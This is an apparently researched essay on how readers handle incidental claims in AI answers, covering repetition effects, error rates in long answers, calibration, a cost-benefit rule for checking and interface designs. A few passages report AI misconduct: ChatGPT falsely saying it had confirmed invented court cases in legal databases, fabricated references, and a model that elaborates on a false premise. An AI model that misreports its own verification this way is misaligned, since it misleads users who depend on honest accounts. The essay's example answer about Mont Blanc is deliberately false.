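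Researchers disagree about why repetition makes a claim seem true. People may recognise a repeated claim, find it familiar or process it more easily, and take any of these as a sign that it is true. Repetition may also strengthen the links in memory between the things the claim mentions. Or people may have learned, often correctly, that true claims are repeated more than false ones. Mattavelli and colleagues point out that several of these processes may work together. If familiarity matters, forgetting the source could make the problem worse, because the reader would no longer know that a date feels familiar only because an assistant mentioned it twice.

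The effect can persist even when people have the knowledge to reject a claim, have been told it is false or stand to earn money for accuracy. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that belief rises most over the first few exposures, so repeating an aside once or twice could make it more believable. According to Mattavelli and colleagues, an earlier study eliminated the effect by asking people to focus on accuracy when they first saw the claims, but only for claims they already knew something about. That instruction would not help a reader who had never heard of the 1786 ascent.

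Turning claims into questions helps. In the experiment with 100 people, half saw every claim as a question, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" For them, repetition made no reliable difference. In two larger experiments, questions weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

Loftus also used questions, but hers produced false memories, probably because they asked about something other than the false detail. "Did anyone climb Mont Blanc in 1788?" can lead a reader to doubt the date, whereas "Who climbed Mont Blanc in 1788?" presupposes that someone climbed it that year.

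Experiments in *Illusory implications* found that seeing a statement can also make people more likely to believe what it implies. A reader who doesn't check a mention of "the Swiss side" of Mont Blanc might later agree that the mountain is partly in Switzerland, a claim the assistant never made.

### When a correction arrives

False information can affect people's reasoning even after they learn that it is wrong. Psychologists call this continued influence. In the best-known experiment, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. When they answered questions about the fire, many still used the paint and gas to explain it, even though they could remember the correction.

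One explanation is that people fail to update their understanding of the event. The paint and gas explain why the fire was so fierce, and without them people have no explanation, so they keep the faulty one. Another possibility is that people store both the false claim and the correction but fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. A question about the smoke may remind them of the paint but not of the correction.

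Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better if it gave evidence of another cause, such as arson. This fits the first explanation, because the new cause fills the gap. It doesn't rule out the second, because arson also gives people something else to retrieve when they think about the fire. Rapp and colleagues describe a similar competition in memory. A reader who learns the false claim that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky still has the older, correct answer, Frankfort, in memory, but the false one may come to mind more easily.

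Corrections usually do some good. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that refuting a false belief rarely makes people more convinced of it. *Debriefing works* followed up participants who had been debriefed after a study of fake news. They rated the invented stories from that study as less truthful (18.9 on average) than invented stories they had not seen before (22.1), even though repetition usually makes a claim seem more true.

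Some asides should be easier to correct than others. The correction "It was 1786, not 1788" supplies the right date, and nothing else in the answer about Mont Blanc depends on it. The false remark about pressure cookers, like the paint in the warehouse, explains something. A reader who has accepted that a lower boiling point makes food cook faster will need a new explanation as well as a correction. This follows from the updating account, but the experiments did not test it with asides.

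### The correction that never comes

A bigger problem for most asides is that nobody corrects them. In the experiments on continued influence, the researchers knew which claim was false and showed participants the correction. With an AI answer, someone has to notice the error first. Thousands of people read a false date in a newspaper, and one of them may write in, but an AI answer often has only one reader.

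Correcting the main answer may leave the aside uncorrected. Suppose the assistant says that water boils at 48 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc, then apologises and changes the figure to the correct 84 °C when the user objects. If both answers begin with "first climbed in 1788", the user has seen the false date twice. The correction could raise or lower their trust in the rest of the answer. The experiments on continued influence cannot show which, because they tested belief in the corrected claim, not in other claims that came with it.

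A user may hear weeks later that the assistant often gets historical dates wrong, and decide to stop believing the ones it gave them. But they can do that only for dates they remember getting from the assistant.

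## Are models less accurate or less calibrated on asides?

Unchecked asides do less harm if they are rarely false. The evidence on how often models get them wrong is mixed. In tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, accuracy fell as answers grew longer, which suggests that added details are less reliable. But when researchers compared the claims that settled a question with the other claims in the answer, the ones that settled it were wrong more often.

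A model can make more mistakes in asides and still be calibrated if its confidence is lower there to match. No published study seems to have tested whether models are worse calibrated on asides than on main answers.

### Counting the true claims in an answer

To measure accuracy within an answer, researchers split it into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. They then check each claim against evidence and calculate factual precision:

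factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims.

The example answer about Mont Blanc might yield five claims: water boils at about 84 °C on the summit, climbers first reached the summit in 1788, the boiling point is the same on the Swiss and Italian sides, pressure cookers save time, and pressure cookers lower the boiling point of water. Evidence supports only the 84 °C boiling point and the time saved, so factual precision is 2/5, or 40%. If only the boiling point were wrong, the answer would score 80%, because the score depends on how many claims are wrong and not on which ones.

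The result also depends on what evidence the checker uses. FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, compares each claim in a biography with the person's Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not name the film's director, so FActScore counted the claim as an error. Correct asides are especially likely to be miscounted this way, because they are often about something other than the subject of the page.

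Zhao and colleagues therefore built a checker that looks for support in Wikipedia first and runs a Google search for any claim that Wikipedia does not support. On 786 claims that three people had also checked, the checker agreed with the majority 89% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore.

### Longer answers contain a larger share of errors

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The number of errors grows much faster than the length, because longer answers make more claims and get a larger share of them wrong. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word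 one, it contains more than eight times as many errors.

In the biographies, the first sentence was the most accurate, at 97.1%. The second scored 92.0%, and all sentences after the first averaged 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline.

One possibility was that early errors lead to later ones. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no reliable effect on claims after that. The researchers also changed facts in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than before, and average accuracy across all later sentences rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

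A wrong birth date, however, constrains the rest of a biography less than a wrong profession does. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. When they asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers. To measure this tendency, they split long answers into claims, turned each claim into up to three questions, and had the same model answer them without seeing the original text. A score of 1 means the separate answers never contradicted the long one. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on biographies, and four other models scored between 0.68 and 0.82. The score measures consistency, not truth, but it suggests that a false main answer can lead to false details when those details have to fit it.

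Zhao and colleagues tested another possible reason, that models lose accuracy as the text they have already written gets longer. They had GPT-4o write 200 words about a person's career after a section of about 100 to 500 words on the person's early or personal life. The career section scored between 92% and 93% however long the earlier section was.

The remaining explanation was facts exhaustion, meaning that a model uses up the facts it can state reliably and turns to ones it states less reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at equal length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the text was split between two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4%, compared with 82.5% when each text covered one topic.

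Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. Their results show that accuracy falls when a model has to keep adding detail on one topic, but they cannot directly show what the model knows. One of their examples doesn't fit the explanation neatly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly said that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version dated his term from February 2010, so the model could produce a different date when it wrote less.

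### Later in the answer is not the same as off the question

Later sentences are only a rough stand-in for asides. A request for a biography has no single main answer, so a birthplace in the first sentence and a prize in the tenth both answer the request. First sentences also tend to contain easy facts, such as what the person is famous for. And an aside can come first, as the date 1788 does in the Mont Blanc answer.

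Facts exhaustion could even make asides more accurate than main answers. The user's question sets the topic of the main answer, but asides can draw on any facts the model reliably gets right. An aside on a new subject makes more of these facts available. A model might therefore get a hard question wrong but give accurate background.

Some of the decline may also reflect missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues count a claim as an error if neither Wikipedia nor a search supports it, but an obscure claim can be true and still be hard to confirm. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia of what language models know, includes an audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As articles got further from the starting topic, the share of claims confirmed by evidence fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share shown to be false stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable. Some of those are presumably false too,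 but the error rate can depend heavily on whether unverifiable claims are counted as errors.

### Vital claims scored lower than the rest

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available comparison of main answers with other claims. In the study, GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph response to each of 6,733 queries, which ranged from questions with a single answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system, to open-ended requests, such as one for a biography. GPT-4o then split each response into claims and labelled each one vital, okay or less important for answering the query, without considering whether it was true.

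Answers to the single-answer questions averaged 22.4 claims, of which only 4.3 were vital. Another 7.7 were okay and 10.4 were less important. Wanner and colleagues calculated precision for the vital claims alone, as part of a set of measures they call VITAL:

VITAL precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims.

The table compares it with ordinary factual precision for the unaltered responses.

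| Type of query | Claims per response | Vital claims | Precision, all claims | Precision, vital claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 22.4 | 4.3 | 82.6% | 72.8% |
| Open-ended | 29.0 | 11.3 | 83.6% | 82.7% |

For single-answer questions, vital claims scored almost ten points lower than claims in general, the opposite of what we would expect if models were less accurate on asides. The averages imply a precision of roughly 85% for non-vital claims and 73% for vital ones. For open-ended queries, where the main answer is hard to identify, vital claims and claims in general scored almost the same.

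Wanner and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary precision barely drops when the main answer is wrong, not to compare main answers with asides. When they had GPT-4o falsify the key fact in each response, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux, ordinary precision for single-answer questions fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%, while VITAL precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. The share of responses with any unsupported vital claim rose from 45% to 90%. Since about four in five claims in these responses were not vital, a published precision score for such answers mostly reflects their supporting and background material.

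There are several reasons not to conclude that asides are safer than main answers. The non-vital claims included obvious ones, such as "X is a song" in an answer to a question about a song, which raise the score but tell users nothing new. A fair comparison would leave out claims already contained in the question. A single mistake in the main answer can also make several vital claims wrong if the response repeats it in different words. And a non-vital claim could still be a step towards the answer rather than an aside.

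The checking could also be at fault. Wanner and colleagues checked claims against documents that came with the questions, and a vital claim could be true without appearing in them. However, documents chosen for a question should cover its answer better than they cover incidental facts, so gaps in the evidence should lower the score for asides more. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge compared biography claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of them as contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 themselves and overturned 15.

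### Extra claims and missing facts

Precision counts only what an answer includes. An answer could score 100% by stating one true fact and leaving out everything else that mattered. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also measure recall, which is the share of relevant facts that an answer covers. They collect these facts from retrieved documents, and a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for how central it is to the topic (s). The importance of a fact is

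importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the weight of each rating. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the Mont Blanc question has three reference facts. The boiling point gets 5 for both relevance and centrality, so its importance is 2. The fall in air pressure with height gets 3 for both, so its importance is 1. The year of the first ascent gets 1 for relevance and 2 for centrality, so its importance is 0.25. An answer that omits only the year covers two of the three facts, or 67%, but its weighted recall is 3/3.25, or 92%.

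Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that the models covered the few most important facts better than the full set of facts. This shows that models tend to include the main points, but not that they get them right more often than the asides.

Their results also suggest that extra claims can add errors without adding much useful information. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact, compared with about five for GPT-4o mini. Gemini covered slightly more of the facts (44.4% vs. 42.6%), but its precision was ten points lower (28.6% vs. 38.6%). The models also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only reason.

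These precision scores are far below those Zhao and colleagues reported. None of the six models scored above 14.1% on biographies. The scores are lower mainly because Jafari and colleagues accepted only claims that their retrieved documents supported. Most of the rejected claims were neither supported nor contradicted by the documents, and a smaller share were contradicted.

### Confidence in claims

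A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort claims into groups, or bins, by the model's confidence. In each bin, they find the gap between average confidence and the share of claims that are correct, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more claims:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of claims in bin k and N is the total number of claims.

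Suppose a model makes 60 claims in main answers, of which 57 (95%) are right, and 40 claims in asides, of which 30 (75%) are right. If it is 95% confident in each main-answer claim and 75% confident in each aside, its ECE is zero, even though its asides are wrong five times as often. If it is 95% confident in every claim, all 100 fall into one bin with an accuracy of 87%, and the ECE is 0.08. The ECE would be zero for the main answers alone and 0.20 for the asides alone.

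A direct test would make this separate calculation with real answers. The closest published work, *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), rates each claim for both correctness and relevance to the question, but it compares the model's confidence with the product of the two ratings. A true aside with a relevance of 0.2 therefore scores 0.2, and a model that is rightly 90% sure of it looks badly overconfident. The product is a reasonable measure of how useful an answer is, but it cannot show whether a model is overconfident about the truth of its asides.

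When Yuan and colleagues asked models for a single confidence score for a whole answer, the score tended to be close to the model's score for the claim it was surest of. If that claim is the main answer, a high overall score could hide doubt about the background claims. They tested Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are all old models now.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) measured calibration claim by claim in six models, again without separating claims by relevance. With the paper's method, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions and false premises. A simpler adjustment of the model's confidence gave 0.096 and 0.118, so the gap depends heavily on the method. Still, a model may be confidently wrong when an aside repeats a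 popular mistake.

Meyer and colleagues asked a recent model, DeepSeek Flash, for five claims about each of 20 people and a confidence score for each claim, without any special training to improve the scores. Of the 88 claims that Wikipedia could settle, 83 were right and five were wrong. The model's average confidence was 0.92 for the right claims and 0.83 for the wrong ones, but a reader would probably not take a score of 0.83 as a warning. Overall, the model was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of about 91% and an accuracy of 94%. These figures are rough because there were only five errors. They also don't show whether the model does worse on asides than on main answers, because the researchers asked only for separate facts about each person.

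The claim that models are worse calibrated on asides is untested, but there is an indirect argument for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave their preferred answers an average confidence of 88%, and that on a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. If asides tend to concern more obscure facts than main answers do, models should be more overconfident about them. But that premise may be wrong, because models can include asides that are easy to get right.

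### False asides that come from the user

Some false asides come from the user's question. If someone asks how cold it gets at night on the Swiss side of Mont Blanc's summit, an assistant might give a reasonable temperature "for the Swiss side", repeating in passing the user's false assumption that the summit has one. Such an error is particularly hard for the user to catch because it matches what they already believe.

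In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested this with 1,104 yes-or-no questions in German. Each presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. They asked each of three models every question three times, and annotators judged whether each reply rejected the false information, accepted it or left the matter unclear.

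| Model | Rejected | Accepted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

The models sometimes added falsehoods of their own. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama replied that the AfD did resent it, and added that some members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they rejected.

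GPT-4o accepted plausible falsehoods more often than implausible ones. It accepted 18.1% of those about ordinary conference activities, such as giving a speech, and 1.9% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. Kissine and Pantazi's example of the colleague with a camel suggests that people respond to plausibility in a similar way. Sieker and colleagues chose events that people would be expected to reject, so models might accept more of the subtle mistakes that users make. However, the false claim was central to each question, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user mentions something false in passing.

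Newer models still accept some false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to results that Anthropic published for its models, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sieker and colleagues used different questions, so these figures do not show whether Mythos Preview is better or worse than GPT-4o.

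### How far do the older figures still hold?

Much of the detailed evidence on accuracy comes from GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer factual errors. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) cites OpenAI figures showing that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% of GPT-5's. On a later test with prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, Aigazine reports 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The two tests gave very different results for two versions of GPT-5, so their figures cannot be combined into a single trend.

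Even a low error rate per claim can leave errors in many answers. At 0.8% per claim, an answer with 22 claims would have about a 16% chance of containing at least one error, if errors were independent. OpenAI found at least one major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses. That figure may be lower because many of the other errors were minor ones of the kind that asides contain, or because the responses had fewer than 22 claims or the errors clustered in a few responses.

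Published results for the models of late 2026 are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases are a poor guide to those in ordinary use. It checked whether each response contained any error, without separating main answers from asides. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

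Newer models do not improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that, when it cannot look anything up, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. That result concerns main answers. A model can leave out an aside it is unsure of, so how often it declines to answer is weak evidence of how careful it is with asides.

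GPT-4o's error rates therefore probably overstate those of current models. Nobody seems to have tested whether the latest models still become less accurate as their answers get longer, or whether their main answers are still less accurate than the material around them. Web search could also have changed which parts of an answer are most accurate. An assistant that searches for what the user asked may get the main answer from a good source but still add incidental details, such as the date of a first ascent, from memory.

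## When is it reasonable to check asides less?

Checking asides less can be sensible even if models get them wrong more often, because an aside can take as long to check as a main answer and the reader is less likely to need it. Kubsch points out that someone who checks everything repeats the work that the assistant was supposed to save, and advises scrutinising a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. But a dubious claim does no harm if nobody uses it, so the reader also has to consider what is at stake.

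### A rule for deciding what to check

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being false and a probability u of being used. Let h be the harm if the reader uses it while it is false, d the chance that a check would reveal the falsehood, and c the cost of checking. The claim is worth checking when

p × u × h × d > c.

The left side is the average harm a check prevents, in the same units as c, such as minutes of the reader's time. The table uses illustrative values, with h = 100, d = 0.9 and c = 1.

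| Claim | p | u | Harm prevented | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | 0.03 | 1 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Aside the reader will probably not use | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.81 | No |
| Aside the reader is a little more likely to use | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.62 | Yes |

The aside is three times as likely to be false as the main answer, but a reader with a 10% chance of using it should still skip the check. Checking becomes worthwhile once that chance passes about 12%.

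The rule applies equally to asides and main answers. For a reader on warfarin, a passing remark that ibuprofen is safe to take with it has such a high u and h that it is worth checking even if it is very unlikely to be false.

Readers can sometimes tell which asides are more likely to be false. Kubsch cites a 2026 check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without grounding them in the literature. In that check, 44.5% of the references were fabricated. With the other values unchanged, a reference like that is worth checking if there is even a 2.5% chance that the reader will use it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of human writing more consistently than it preserves sources or exact wording. If so, a citation or quotation mentioned in passing deserves more suspicion than a general remark.

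The method of checking matters too, because a check that rarely catches errors is worth little. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, describes two American lawyers fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access.

People seem to weigh some of these factors already. Guigon, Geay and Charpentier, in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, argue that whether people accept, reject or investigate a claim depends less on its accuracy than on how useful they expect it to be for their goals. But those goals can be emotional or social, so people may leave a claim unchecked because they would rather not know.

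### Nobody knows which asides they will reuse

It is hard for readers to estimate how likely they are to use an aside when they first read it, but they can wait and check it only if they need it. In the example with a 10% chance of use, checking straight away takes 1 unit of effort and prevents 0.81 units of harm, a net loss of 0.19. Waiting takes only 0.1 units of effort on average, because the reader needs the aside one time in ten, and it prevents the same harm, a net gain of 0.71.

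Waiting to check a claim until it is needed works only if the reader then remembers that they never checked it. If there is a 20% chance that the reader will use the claim, checking it immediately gains 0.62, while waiting gains 1.42 if the reader always remembers. Waiting is therefore better only for readers who remember more than about 44% of the time. That rate may be optimistic, given how often Zindulka and colleagues' participants forgot after a week that an idea had come from a chatbot.

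People also sometimes have no obvious moment to check an aside before they use it. Someone who picked up the false remark about pressure cookers may rely on it while cooking without remembering where they read it.

### Small risks add up

The responses to single-answer questions that Wanner and colleagues studied contained about 18 claims each that were not vital to the answer. If 18 asides are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

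1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60.

That is an average of 0.9 errors per answer. If errors cluster, fewer answers contain any, but the average stays the same.

This alone doesn't show that readers should check more, because the time spent checking adds up too. Someone who reads ten such answers a day would meet nearly 3,300 false asides in a year and, with a 10% chance of using each one, rely on about 330 of them. Checking all 65,700 asides they read that year would take about 1,100 hours at a minute each.

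But one search can sometimes check several claims. A page about Mont Blanc could settle both the date of the first ascent and whether the mountain has a Swiss side. If a search takes 1 unit of effort and checking each claim would prevent harm equivalent to 0.81 units, neither claim justifies a search alone, but the two together justify one.

The total also matters to anyone who uses the whole answer. A reader can reasonably think that each of the 18 asides is probably true but that at least one is probably false. (Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence in a book but apologise in the preface for its errors.) Someone who pastes the entire answer into a report uses every aside, so u is 1 for all of them. At 95% reliability, a check on each would prevent 4.5 of harm, which is well above the effort it takes.

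### Leaving a claim unchecked without believing it

A reader who skips a check doesn't have to believe the claim. They can think the date 1788 is probably right and still decline to repeat it. Guigon and colleagues similarly recommend keeping confidence in proportion to the evidence for claims that people cannot verify at the time. Magnus sees less room for this when someone edits a chatbot's draft, because the editor must either believe each sentence or check it. But the editor can also delete an aside, since the main answer does not need it.

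A reader can also believe something weaker than what the answer says. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares this to reading a clock. Someone who sees 1:55:06 usually concludes only that it is about 1:55, and someone who knows that the clock runs ten minutes fast concludes that it is about 1:45. Similarly, a reader who expects an assistant's dates to be slightly off could take "1788" to mean the late eighteenth century, which would be correct. But this works only if the errors follow a stable pattern. It would not help with the remark about pressure cookers, which is the opposite of the truth.

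People probably can't keep treating unchecked asides as uncertain for long. Experiments by Pantazi, Marsh and their colleagues suggest that a claim can outlast the caution that came with it, although they did not measure how firmly people believe an aside they have chosen not to check. Guigon and colleagues note that training has improved calibration among people who forecast political events, but say it is still unclear whether similar training would work for misinformation or whether its effects would last.

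### Does a reader need a reason to believe?

Philosophers disagree about when someone is justified in believing what another person says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that people are entitled to believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Both views allow a reader to leave an aside unchecked, but they differ on whether the reader may then believe it.

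Some everyday cases support anti-reductionism. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing that the hotel is three blocks away, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey offers a case for the other side, in which someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped. It seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it without knowing anything about how aliens communicate.

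Many reductionists require reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular kind of subject. A cook who has often found an assistant right about cooking may have such reasons for the boiling point, but not for the date of the first ascent. On this view, the cook should withhold judgment on the date because they have no record of the assistant's accuracy on that subject, not because they didn't ask for the date.

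An anti-reductionist would say the cook may believe the date unless there is reason to doubt it. Knowing that assistants sometimes invent dates may already be such a reason. Some anti-reductionists also require hearers to watch for reasons to doubt. On their view, readers who stop watching when they reach an aside lose the right to believe it, even if it is true.

Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, suggests a way to bring the two sides closer. A hearer could count as having positive reasons to believe a statement if it has passed through their epistemic vigilance without raising doubt. But Reboul also argues that presupposed content can escape this vigilance because hearers mostly assess the main content. A reader who never considered whether Mont Blanc has a Swiss side would then have no such reason to believe that it does.

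These theories were made for human speakers. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, explains that the standard accounts exclude machines because machines lack intentions, cannot take responsibility for what they say, and are not proper objects of trust. But *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that claims about the speaker leave the dispute about hearers open, so excluding machines doesn't settle what readers need.

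Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a stricter view in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, so a machine's statement gives no reason for belief unless one or more people accept responsibility for it. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but Freiman notes that she does not think learning that a voice is automated necessarily undermines a passenger's grounds for believing it. However, a railway company takes responsibility for its train times, and it is less clear who does so for a date that an assistant adds unasked.

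Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that even a highly reliable source may not provide knowledge. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is not trustworthy if a design flaw means that it nearly fails on every jump. Likewise, an accurate claim is not safe to trust if it could easily have been wrong. For example, GPT-4o gave conflicting dates for an Indian judge's appointment. Pritchard concludes that people cannot gain knowledge by trusting generative AI. A reader who accepts this could still skip the check, because the checking rule depends on the consequences of being wrong, not on whether the reader has knowledge.

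Others are more optimistic. Iizuka reports a talk in which the philosopher Adam Carter defended anti-reductionism about ChatGPT on the grounds that users can filter what it tells them. Iizuka shows how this could work with a simple model. If a source is right with probability a, and the reader correctly judges true and false claims with probability b, then the probability that a claim the reader believes is true is

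ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

If a source is right only 60% of the time but a reader judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, the claims the reader accepts are about 93% likely to be true. If the reader judges correctly only 60% of the time, that falls to 69%, and a reader who does no better than chance gains nothing from filtering. Iizuka warns that nobody yet knows how well people filter claims from AI, which may not show the signs of error that people show. Filtering is likely to be weakest for asides if readers examine them less.

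The philosophers He and Yang, whom Mizrahi quotes, propose that believing a machine's statement is justified, at least provisionally, if the machine is robustly truthful and cautious. An assistant that adds details it is unsure of would fail the requirement of caution, even if its main answers were accurate.

### Testing the whole answer with an aside

Checking an aside can be useful when the reader already knows its subject. A user who cannot judge the boiling point on Mont Blanc may know how a pressure cooker works, and can easily test the assistant on that. In 2023, for example, Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. ChatGPT wrote in one reply that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who has read the name can see that this is wrong, and Magnus says this sentence alone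 might be reason to discount everything else ChatGPT said about the thesis.

A false aside is stronger evidence of an error in the main answer when errors tend to occur together. The main answer and the aside in the table are false 3% and 9% of the time. If their errors had the weak correlation of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found between neighbouring claims, finding that the aside was false would raise the chance of an error in the main answer from 3% to about 8%. Finding that the aside was true would lower it only to about 2.5%, and the main answer would still be worth checking.

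Magnus also doubts that a correct claim should reassure readers about the rest of an answer. It would be a coincidence if an ordinary source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. But he found that ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy of science, and then give a completely wrong account of the related thesis. A reader who used inductive risk as a test would have been misled. This may happen because widely discussed subjects are the ones readers are most likely to know and models are most likely to get right. Magnus used GPT-3.5, and newer models may handle this example correctly, but the test fails in the same way wherever a model is good on familiar subjects and poor on obscure ones.

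The test can mislead in other ways too. If an assistant looked up only the main answer, a wrong date is little evidence of whether the boiling point is right. Readers can also have mistaken beliefs. Someone who believes that pressure cookers lower the boiling point of water would accept the specimen answer and lose confidence in one that got the physics right.

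## Which interface designs help readers check what they would skip?

An interface can help readers check asides by showing which claims are doubtful or by making each claim quicker to check. Researchers have tried both approaches with AI answers, but none of the experiments described here counted errors in asides separately from those in main answers. The experiments' relevance to asides therefore depends largely on whether the design directs readers to individual claims or only rates the whole answer.

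### A ranked list of doubtful passages

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an interface that picks out and ranks doubtful passages in a long answer. Before building it, they watched 12 daily users of language models read AI-written biographies and explanations of historical events and scientific concepts. Participants highlighted anything they doubted and thought aloud about what they would do next.

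Exact dates, numbers, names and titles often made participants suspicious. They usually wanted to look these details up, partly because a search would settle the matter quickly, so a precise date such as 1788 might attract more checks than a vague remark. But participants let some doubts go even though they had been asked to look for doubtful claims. One said he could keep a doubtful point in mind without investigating it if it did not much affect his understanding of the text. Many asides have little effect on a reader's understanding.

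U-Lens uses grammatical rules and a language model to select passages, ranging from single words to whole sections. It then estimates the probability P that a passage is supported by evidence, using signals recorded while the model was writing the text. The priority of a passage is

priority = 1 − P.

If P were 0.95 for the boiling point on Mont Blanc and 0.60 for the date of the first ascent, their priorities would be 0.05 and 0.40, so the date would come first. U-Lens also checks for statements that conflict with each other and scores them separately. The user sees highlights in the answer and a ranked list beside it. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

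U-Lens ranks claims only by how unsure the model seemed when writing them, so a doubtful aside can rank high even if it matters little to the user's question. If U-Lens ranked claims by importance instead, the date would fall to the bottom of the list however doubtful it was. But ranking by doubt alone can put a serious error low on the list. A false remark about a drug interaction would come below a doubtful date if the model had seemed surer of the remark.

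Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people, who each reviewed two AI-written texts before passing them on to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other saw only a label on each sentence showing whether its estimated support was low, medium or high. Participants could make five checks per text. This limit suits the study of incidental claims because it forced them to choose what to skip, as readers do when they are short of time.

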